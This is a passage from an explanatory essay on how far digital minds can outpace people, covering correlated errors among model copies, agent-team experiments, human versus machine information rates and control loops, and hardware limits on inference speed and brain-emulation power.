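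Copying a manager would let it attend to more work at once, but no single copy would know everything that the copies know. They would still have to combine their findings to make decisions that affect the whole company. If 10,000 copies each wrote a 1,000-token report, the reports would total 10 million tokens, about 78 times as much as a model can read in a 128,000-token session. Copies could summarise the reports for other copies, but each summary would leave out details, as it does in a human firm.

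### Copies make the same mistakes

Asking several people to estimate the price of a house and averaging their answers usually helps, because some guess too high and others too low. This works less well when they make the same mistakes. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the average's error is

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

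Increasing *n* shrinks only the second part. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand estimates are about as good as five independent ones.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It examined 160 questions that all 37 models in a test got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 per cent, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

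Better models do not necessarily solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Models with shared characteristics also agreed more often. Some pairs with no publicly known connection made almost identical errors, perhaps because different companies train on much of the same text.

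*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether taking a majority vote of 15 models helps. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. These shared mistakes explain only part of the gap, because the vote also included weaker models.

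These studies compared different models. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they should share at least as many misconceptions as different models do. Their answers can still vary because the software picks tokens partly at random, so a vote among copies can correct occasional slips, but not a false belief they all learned in training.

Many attempts help much more if there is a reliable way to recognise a right answer. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. The vote could not identify which model was right. But if a thousand copies try to write a program that passes a set of tests, the operator can run the tests and keep any program that passes.

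### Experiments with teams of agents

An agent is an AI system that works on a task in steps, using tools such as web search and responding to the results. Researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents. These comparisons show when more copies help, but not whether the teams would beat people.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a co-ordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and the fourth combined discussion with a co-ordinator. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The study covered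 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

The table gives each team's average score relative to a single agent's.

| Type of task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office work | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
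| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis gained most because agents could research different aspects of a company at the same time. The Minecraft tasks needed a short series of steps, each depending on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object. A team with a co-ordinator assigned the recipe, the list of available materials and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Their messages took up computing that a single agent could have used for the task.

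Co-ordination generally added a lot of overhead relative to a single agent, from 58 per cent when agents worked separately to 515 per cent when they had both discussion and a co-ordinator. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents under a co-ordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra computing caused by mistakes between agents. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

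Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This pattern may not hold everywhere, because the study's statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results. The software and typed-command tests also used only 20 tasks for each combination, so differences of 2 per cent there mean little. Because the budget was fixed, the experiment tested the effect of dividing a given amount of computing among agents. An operator with spare chips can add a second agent without taking computing away from the first.

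Several studies from 2026 tested larger budgets. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of up to 16 workers did better than single agents, but at a substantially higher cost. The teams may have done better simply because they made more attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a team of ten with the best of ten agents that worked alone for the same length of time. On one task, the team scored 79.0 on average and the best of the separate agents scored 69.1. Teams also did better on eight of the 12 tasks, so sharing discoveries can improve results beyond what extra attempts achieve.

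The same study found that managers made teams worse. On one task, the best of ten teams with a manager scored 68.4, while the average team without one scored 76.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on financial analysis, by contrast, the team with a co-ordinator did best. The difference may be because a financial report divides into known parts that a manager can assign, while agents searching for a better solution benefit more from following up each other's latest discoveries.

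*AgentFugue* (2026) used one to eight copies of the same model, which shared their findings while answering difficult web research questions. As copies were added, each copy's accuracy rose at first but levelled off at about five copies. Each copy also made fewer searches because it could use the others' work. The final result kept improving with more copies because they still produced different answers to choose from. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, then rose as co-ordination took up more of the work.

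Much larger teams exist, but the evidence about them is weaker. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks with its model Claude Opus 5.5, and scores kept rising as teams grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to produce its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. The researchers did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result does not show how much the additional agents contributed.

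## What is gained by connecting a mind directly to sensors and machines?

Each copy of a digital mind needs information about the world and a way to act on it. A direct connection to sensors and machines provides both without a screen, eyes or hands in between. It can reduce latency, because the signal passes through fewer steps, and it can offer more bandwidth. Some tasks need only low latency or only high bandwidth.

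### From sensor to actuator

Suppose someone drives a delivery vehicle from an office. A camera films the road and a screen shows the video. The driver sees a child step out, decides to brake and pulls a lever that signals the brakes. The brakes are the *actuator*, the part that acts on the world. In a directly connected vehicle, a computer reads the sensors, decides what to do and signals the brakes itself.

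Researchers have measured some of these steps. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). *Artificial Stupidity* reports that the brain needs up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second when pointing with a mouse, but less than half a bit per second with a brain–computer interface. The figures for the eye and the decision come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024).

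| Step | Person: delay | Person: bits per second | Direct connection: delay | Direct connection: bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | up to 17 ms | 5 million | 2 ms | up to 1 billion |
| Display | up to 17 ms | 5 million | no such step | no such step |
| Eye and visual brain | up to 100 ms | 1.6 billion entering one eye, 100 million or less leaving it | no such step | no such step |
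| Decision | 100 ms | about 10 | 5 ms | up to 1,000 |
| Hand and lever, or command cable | 50 ms | about 5 | 3 ms | up to 1 billion |
| Actuator | same brakes | same brakes | same brakes | same brakes |

The camera and screen each produce 60 pictures a second, so the wait for a new one can be up to 17 milliseconds. The delays for the human decision and hand, and all the delays for the direct connection, are round numbers for illustration. With these numbers, a human reaction takes 250 milliseconds and a machine loop takes 10. A machine this fast would need radar or a faster camera. The billion bits per second is the capacity of an ordinary gigabit network cable.

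A better screen would barely help this driver. It could save at most 17 of about 284 milliseconds, and the eye already takes in far more information than the driver can use.

### How much information people can use

A bit here is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick one option out of 1,024. Zheng and Meister measure a person's information rate by asking how many different things that person could do in the next second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in that second, which is about 10 bits.

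The full calculation starts with an advanced typist, who manages 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit of information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, which works out at about 4 bits per second.

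People seem to take information in about as slowly as they type it out, which suggests that the fingers are not the slow part. Zheng and Meister looked at feats in which people take in information first and use their hands later. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a pack of cards, which is 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or only 4.9 bits per second.

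"About 10" is a rough centre for these measurements, which in Zheng and Meister's list range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between buttons in a laboratory to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. Even the highest figure is tiny next to the 1.6 billion bits per second that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit. *The restless brain* puts the flow of visual information at 10 billion bits per second arriving at the retina, 1 million leaving the eye, 10,000 reaching the visual cortex and 100 or fewer in conscious awareness. The two sources' figures for the optic nerve differ by a factor of 100, but in both the brain discards nearly everything before it can affect a decision.

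Speech seems faster. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found an average of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). To reach 39 bits per second, speakers would need about eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, or five at 8 bits each.

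Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, estimated a much lower rate for English conversation, about 13 bits per second. They used a language model to estimate each word's probability *p*, given roughly the previous half-minute of talk, and counted the word's information as −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A word with a probability of one half carries one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. "Protein" is rare, so it carries many bits by itself, but it carries far fewer at the end of a sentence about the health benefits of fish. The average was 4 bits per word. Bergey and DeDeo attribute the gap between 39 and 13 bits per second to this use of context. If people predict each other's words better than the model does, the true rate is lower than 13.

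The higher figure better reflects how much sound a listener has to decode, while the lower one better reflects how much someone following the conversation learns from a spoken instruction.

### What the 10 bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including these would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes how conscious and unconscious control work together when someone solves a Rubik's cube. The person chooses a turn only a few times a second. The spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism then handle grip, force and timing, none of which adds to the 10 bits.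 Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans.

The estimate therefore applies much better to an operator picking a target or approving a payment than to a cyclist keeping her balance. A practised driver stays in lane largely by habit, but has to notice a child ahead and decide to brake.

Comparing a person's 10 bits per second with a cable's billion is also misleading, because the cable's figure counts raw data and the person's counts only choices that change the result. Measured the same way as the person, a computer that picks one of about 1,000 brake pressures 100 times a second makes choices worth at most 1,000 bits per second, and fewer in practice because each pressure is usually close to the last. The direct connection is therefore up to 100 times as fast as the person, rather than the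 100 million times implied by the cable's raw data rate.

Human information rates also affect reaction times. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. At 5 bits per second, each doubling of the choices adds 0.2 seconds, so going from two possible responses to eight adds 0.4 seconds. Fitts later measured hand movements in a similar way. In a common version of his formula, reaching a target of width *W* at distance *D* takes log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*W* + 1) bits. Reaching a button 2 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away takes 4 bits, or about 0.8 seconds at 5 bits per second, a delay that a program avoids by sending its command directly to the machine.

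### A vehicle at 20 metres per second

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) covers 5 metres during a human reaction of 250 milliseconds and 0.2 metres during a machine control loop of 10 milliseconds. If a large AI model has to process the scene first and takes one second to do so, the vehicle travels 20 metres before it starts to slow down.

Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another 25 metres in every case.

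| Who decides | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching an obstacle 25.2 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-millisecond controller | 0.2 m | 25.2 m | 0 km/h |
| Person, 250 milliseconds | 5 m | 30 m | 32 km/h |
| Large model, 1 second | 20 m | 45 m | 64 km/h |

The controller reacts 25 times as fast as the person, but its stopping distance is only 16 per cent shorter because the brakes and tyres are the same. That difference still matters a great deal to the child. The comparison also understates the controller's advantage, since 250 milliseconds is quick for a driver who was not expecting to stop.

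The large model does worst even though it has the same direct connection as the controller. Replacing human eyes and hands saves time only if the replacement is faster. A model that can recognise an unusual hazard may need far more calculation than a program that only checks whether something is in the way. Sotala expected a faster mind's advantage to be especially noticeable in time-critical decisions, but these can be the decisions current large models handle worst.

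### Slow planners with fast controllers

Robot designers deal with this by using two models. A large one interprets the scene and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", then passes a short numerical summary to a small one. The small model combines the latest summary with fresh readings from the robot's cameras and joints, and sends commands to the motors without waiting for the next summary.

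Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots released in 2025, has a planner that runs 10 times a second and a controller that runs 120 times a second. The same year, the robotics company Figure reported that the planner in its Helix system runs 7 to 9 times a second and the controller 200 times. In 2026 it added a third network in Helix 02, which runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. All these rates come from the companies themselves. This arrangement resembles Jiang's account of people, in which a goal changes slowly while the body and lower parts of the nervous system carry out the movement.

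A control rate is different from a reaction time. A controller that sends 200 commands a second sends one every 5 milliseconds, but if the cameras and the calculation add 80 milliseconds, each command is based on a scene that is already 80 milliseconds old. The planner's delay matters too. A robot might correct its grip on a slipping cup almost at once but keep lifting the wrong cup until the planner detects the mistake.

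Human-operated machines can use fast controllers too. With anti-lock brakes, the driver decides to stop and the car adjusts the brake pressure at each wheel many times a second. A direct connection gives a digital mind an advantage over this driver only in the tasks the driver still does, such as deciding when to brake.

### Clicking through screens or calling software directly

An AI agent that does office work may have no motors to control, but it can still have to use equipment designed for people. Many agents operate ordinary software by receiving a picture of the screen, deciding where to click or what to type, and waiting for the next picture. An agent can instead use an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands for requesting data from another program or making it do something.

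Suppose an agent has to copy 50 addresses into a customer database. If each address takes six clicks or entries, and the model needs two seconds per action, the job takes 10 minutes. With an API, the agent might spend 20 seconds writing a short program that makes all 50 changes in 5 seconds. A clerk who needs 30 seconds per address would take 25 minutes. The clicking agent is two and a half times as fast as the clerk, and the API agent is 60 times as fast, even though both agents could use the same model. If the model needed six seconds per action instead of two, the clicking agent would take 30 minutes and be slower than the clerk.

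Reading data from a screen also wastes bandwidth. An uncompressed image of a standard high-definition screen contains about 50 million bits, while an address of 100 letters stored as text takes up only 800. The agent can also read the stored text without mistaking a 1 for an l. But many programs have no API, or have one that covers only some of their functions. A mistake in the agent's program could also damage all 50 records before anyone sees the first.

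Zheng and Meister make a similar point about roads, which engineers designed for human drivers, who process 10 bits per second. They expect that people will rebuild roads for machines that process kilobits per second once the last human driver retires. Until then, faster machine drivers will have to share the road with slower human ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the form and scale of AI systems' interfaces to the world will matter greatly, but their forecasts leave these interfaces out. The forecasts may therefore overstate how soon extra computing power would speed up work where AI systems still rely on interfaces built for humans.

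A mind can also have access to data without being able to make sense of it. Sotala discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a digital mind could have new senses designed for particular kinds of data. Human vision recognises a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. A "codic cortex" would do something similar for software, by recognising that two differently written programs carry out the same calculation. An early brain emulation would lack such a sense and, as Moravec expected of uploads, would have to turn the data into something it could see or handle, much as the clicking agent does.

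### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how much a mind can compute with how much it can communicate:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate

For a desktop computer, Lawrence divides 10 billion operations per second by 1 billion bits per second and gets 10. For a person, he divides 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would take, by about 100 bits per second and gets 10<sup>16</sup>. A person can share only a tiny fraction of what the brain computes, which he compares to putting a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle-width tyres.

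Both numbers are uncertain. Sotala cites estimates for brain emulation of up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, which would raise the human factor to 10<sup>23</sup>. The machine's factor has risen since 2017. The Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate can each perform about 10<sup>16</sup> simple operations per second, so a chip with a 100-gigabit connection would have a factor of roughly 100,000. That is still 100 billion times lower than Lawrence's figure for people.

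A digital mind loses most of its advantage in communication rate when it has to explain itself in English, whether to a person or to another digital mind. A language model that writes 35 tokens of English per second produces about 26 words. At five bits per word, as in the typist calculation, that is about 130 bits per second, close to the rate Lawrence assumes for a person.

Lawrence argues that this narrow channel makes people build detailed models of one another, which also explains how they can say very little and still be understood. In one of his examples, a man comes home to find his partner sitting silently after her mother's death, and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she understands that he knows, and starts to cry. The sound carries hardly any information, but it is enough because each of them has a detailed model of the other.

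Some evidence supports the idea that limits produce useful structure. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that minimise how much information earlier parts of a message share with later parts. These codes broke messages into separate parts that resemble words and phrases. Real languages also score lower on this measure than artificial baselines. These results show how one kind of limit can lead to language-like structure, but not that a mind without the limit would fail to form abstractions.

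Experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest otherwise, because models did better when they exchanged context states than when they exchanged text. But those models had learned from human writing, so they may have inherited abstractions that people formed while limited to a narrower channel. Designers can also impose a narrow channel where it helps, as when a robot's planner sends its controller only a short summary.

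### Decisions that need few bits

People can already communicate many valuable decisions quickly, because the decisions contain so little information. Whether a surgeon should operate is a one-bit choice. Naming the best of 1,000 candidate drugs takes 10 bits, which a person could type in about a second, but finding out which drug is best may take years. A faster connection between the chemist's brain and the computer would save almost none of that time. Zheng and Meister make the same point about a paralysed person with a robotic exoskeleton, who can ask for a drink in three words and let the machine work out the movements.

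This objection is strong when the task is setting a company's strategy, ruling on a legal case or choosing a research question, but weak when it is balancing a robot or adjusting thousands of valves in a chemical plant, where the machine needs a continuous stream of different commands. It also fails for the braking vehicle, because even a one-bit decision can come too late.

A decision with a short answer may also depend on a lot of evidence. A 300-page case file with 300 words to a page contains about 450,000 bits, at one bit per letter. At the reading rates in Zheng and Meister's list, a judge would need about three to four and a half hours to read it before giving a one-bit verdict. A model that receives the file directly could save most of those hours if it understands the case as well as the judge and nobody has to read the file again to check.

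## How much faster can a digital mind be made to think?

A direct connection helps little if the mind is slow, like the large model that took a second to react to an obstacle. The usual argument that digital minds could be very fast compares computer hardware with neurons. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion steps a second. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, transmit at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. The chip's steps are ten million times as fast as the neuron's, and its signals 2.5 million times as fast.

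One thought takes a great many chip operations, so a mind running on such a chip would not think ten million times as fast as a person. A language model does about two operations for each weight it uses to write a token. A model that uses 49 billion weights needs about 98 billion operations per token, which would take 49 seconds on a processor that did one operation per step at 2 gigahertz. Real AI chips are much faster only because they do thousands of operations at each step.

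The brain also has many neurons working at the same time. It has somewhat fewer than 100 billion, so at their maximum of 200 signals a second each, they could send almost 20 trillion signals a second. That is about 10,000 times the 2 billion steps a second of a processor that does one thing at a time. Most neurons fire far less often than their maximum, but their number still makes up for much of their slowness.

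Comparing steps that have to happen in order is fairer. Bostrom writes that anything the brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred of these. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, counts four sequential calculations in each layer of a typical language model. A 70-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama series has 80 layers, so it needs 320 sequential calculations per token. At 150 tokens per second, roughly the fastest that companies using Nvidia chips offered for this model in 2024, it does 48,000 a second, about 480 times as many as the brain. One of these calculations may achieve either more or less than one round of signals between neurons, so 480 is not a speed-up factor either, but it suggests that the ratio of ten million is a very poor guide to how much faster a digital mind could think.

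### Reading the weights

For every token that a language model writes, the chip must move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that this makes writing different from processing a question. A model can process all the text of a question together and reuse each weight many times, so arithmetic limits its speed. When it writes, it uses each weight only once each time the weight is read from memory, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time.

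Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. They divide much of the network into parts called experts and send each token to a few of them. The weights that a token uses are its active weights, and they set an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active weights

Suppose a model has 49 billion active parameters at one byte each, or 49 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so one chip can generate at most 3,300 / 49, or about 67, tokens per second. If eight chips each read an eighth of the active weights at the same time, the limit is about 540. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips read faster. At 8 terabytes per second, the limits would be about 163 tokens per second on one chip and 1,300 on eight.

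Real systems fall short of these limits. The machines have to store all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would not fit on eight of them. The chips also have to read the context state again for every token. Patel and Singh calculate that for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a 128,000-token context state takes up 43 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the weights. Reading both, rather than the weights alone, lowers the maximum speed by about 23 per cent. Some newer designs compress the context state roughly tenfold, so long documents slow them much less.

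Serving many users at once slows each of them too. If each token uses one expert in *s*, and *b* users share the chips, Erdil estimates that the chips have to read this share of the experts in each round:

1 − (1 − 1/*s*)<sup>*b*</sup>

If each token uses one expert in 20, a single user needs 5 per cent of the experts at a time. Twenty users need 64 per cent, and 100 users need over 99 per cent. These figures assume that each token is equally likely to use any expert, independently of the other tokens. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and eight chips have enough memory to hold them. With the H100's bandwidth, the chips could read nearly all the weights about 26 times a second. Each of the 100 users would get at most 26 tokens per second, compared with 540 for a single user, but together they would get up to 2,600.

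### Why adding chips stops helping

Splitting the weights among more chips shortens the time needed to read them but adds communication. Epoch AI's article of the same title divides the time per token into four parts: arithmetic, reading and writing memory, sending data between chips, and latency, which here means delays that do not depend on how much data the chips send. When chips share a calculation, each computes part of a sum, and they have to combine the parts before the next calculation can start. The messages are small, so more bandwidth barely helps.

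Erdil's simplified model makes it possible to work this out for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at two bytes per parameter. One H100 would need 42.4 milliseconds to read the weights, if they fitted. Each of the 320 calculations ends in an exchange of results, which involves about √*n* chips when *n* chips share the model. At one microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips, the time per token in milliseconds is

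42.4/*n* + 0.64 × (√*n* − 1)

| Chips | Reading weights | Waiting for messages | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, the model gets slower, however much its owner spends. Without latency, operators could keep quadrupling the speed each time they doubled the cost per token. Very large groups of chips would use a better arrangement of connections, so the decline would be less steep than the formula implies, but latency would remain. It can also be much longer than Erdil assumes. Epoch AI reports that with one communication method, a machine of H100s takes 30 microseconds to combine even a single byte. At that rate, 320 exchanges would take 9.6 milliseconds and limit the model to about 104 tokens per second.

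Because of this waiting, speed rises more slowly than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model's maximum speed is proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth and inversely proportional to the square root of its number of parameters. Chips with eight times the bandwidth would run the same model only twice as fast, and a model four times as large would run at half the speed. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token, and it fits Google's measurements of three such models quite well. Their best times were 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. The largest had 67 times as many parameters as the smallest and took eight times as long per token.

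*Speculative decoding* avoids some of the delay by producing several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds its own token. If it accepts the first three of four guesses, one reading gives four tokens instead of one. The extra checking uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI writes that this can double a large model's speed without raising the cost or lowering the quality.

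Text diffusion models work on many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. They start with a passage of blanks or random text and refine it over several rounds. In June 2026, Willison tried Google's DiffusionGemma, which returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its most intelligent model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, and up to 14 times as fast as Standard processing. If both maximums come from the same comparison, Standard processing ran at about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI first offered the faster mode to a small group of companies.

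The speed comes from chips made by Cerebras. Most manufacturers cut a wafer, a large disc of silicon, into many chips, but Cerebras makes each wafer into a single chip, which Willison describes as 57 times the size of an H100. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post for Cerebras, explains that each chip has 44 gigabytes of built-in memory, so the weights can stay next to the circuits that use them. Cerebras divides the model's layers among several wafers, and each token passes from one to the next. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need 23 wafers.

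Earlier fast services often used a smaller model. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, OpenAI's first model on Cerebras chips, reached more than 1,200 tokens per second in February 2026, but it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the regular model was much slower but drew a far better pelican. Ultrafast is a better test of faster thinking because OpenAI presents it as the same model and Er reports no loss of quality.

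These claims come from companies that sell the service. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that both of OpenAI's figures are maximums and that OpenAI did not explain how often requests reach them. It adds that a proper evaluation would need independent measurements. Customers also wait while the system processes the question and uses outside tools. In Cerebras's own test on office tasks, Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast as Standard, rather than 14 times.

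OpenAI has since offered Ultrafast on more common hardware. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post for Nvidia, reports that Ultrafast runs a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the speed of the model's Standard mode. OpenAI used its internal models to help improve the software. Giant chips are evidently not the only way to get a large speed-up. The factors of eight and 14 have different baselines, so they don't show which service is faster.

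The two kinds of hardware can also work together. Investing News Network's press release *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a system in which Nvidia's chips process the question and send the context state to Cerebras's chips, which generate the answer. This division suits the two tasks because arithmetic speed limits how fast a system can process the question, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate the answer.

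### What speed costs

An operator can run a model more cheaply by serving many users with each read of the weights, or faster by serving fewer. In Erdil's simplified analysis, the fastest arrangement costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. But the analysis leaves out limits on network bandwidth, which make speed more expensive in practice.

The price of extra speed varies a lot. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price per token, as Willison reported. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K2 model at four times the speed for four times the price, after a launch discount. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a price of $100 per million tokens written, twice the Standard price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* advertises up to 2.5 times the speed. Companies may charge what customers are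 willing to pay, so these prices are only a rough guide to the companies' costs.

The fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 generated 2.5 times as many tokens per hour at six times the price per token, so it cost 15 times as much per hour. For the same money, a customer could have run 15 ordinary sessions for that hour, which together would have generated six times as many tokens. Paying for speed makes sense when each step depends on the last, but ordinary sessions are much better value for independent tasks, such as writing 15 unrelated letters.

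### Why tokens per second is a poor measure of thought

Models can need very different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would have to write 750 tokens per second to finish writing as soon as Astra would at 250.

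The amount of calculation behind each token varies too. The hardware company Taalas has built a chip specifically for Llama 3.1 8B, and Willison reports that the model runs on it at 17,000 tokens per second. That is about 23 times the maximum for Ultrafast, but the model dates from 2024, has only eight billion parameters, and uses weights that Taalas has rounded heavily. The number of tokens per second also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense.

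Comparing tokens with human thought is harder still, because someone writing a difficult report spends most of the time working out what to write. Ultrafast's maximum of 750 tokens a second is about 560 words a second, or about 280 times the speed of an advanced typist who manages 120 words a minute. A more useful speed-up factor would compare how long the model and the person take to reach equally good answers.

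### Speeding up an emulated brain

The speed-up factor has a clearer meaning for a brain emulation, because its speed can be compared with that of a living brain. Emulating one second of brain activity takes the same number of operations at any speed, so an emulation that runs *k* times as fast needs *k* times as many operations per second.

Sotala cites estimates that running an emulation at normal speed would take from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. With chips that each perform 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, that would require between 100 and a billion chips. Running the emulation 1,000 times as fast would require between 100,000 and a trillion.

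An emulation can run faster without costing more per hour of thought. Suppose its owner uses 1,000 times as many chips, and each chip simulates a thousandth as many neurons. The hardware costs 1,000 times as much per hour, but the emulation finishes an hour's thinking in 3.6 seconds, so each hour of thought costs the same as before. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that the hourly cost should rise roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range, because a brain's work divides easily among many processors. Above some speed, the processors can no longer exchange signals quickly enough, and each further increase in speed becomes more expensive.

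### Signal delay, heat and energy

Signal delay limits how large a fast mind can be. Bostrom calculates that if a signal has to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a ball 60 centimetres across. Under the same limit, an electronic system could occupy 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, about the volume of a dwarf planet.

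That space shrinks as the mind speeds up. A signal on a fast axon takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. An emulation that runs *k* times as fast must deliver the same signal in 1.25/*k* milliseconds, and light travels 375/*k* kilometres in that time. The table gives this distance and the power an emulation would need at the low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, if each operation used one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule).

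| Speed relative to a living brain | Greatest distance across the hardware | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 km | 1 megawatt |
| 1,000 | 375 m | 1 gigawatt |
| 1,000,000 | 38 cm | 1 terawatt |

A living brain uses about 20 watts. An emulation at 1,000 times normal speed could fit in a data centre and would need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. At a million times normal speed, it would release the output of about 1,000 reactors as heat in a space less than 40 centimetres across, and no known cooling system could remove that heat. The high estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would multiply the emulation's power needs by ten million, so even running at normal speed would take roughly three times as much electricity as the world now generates.

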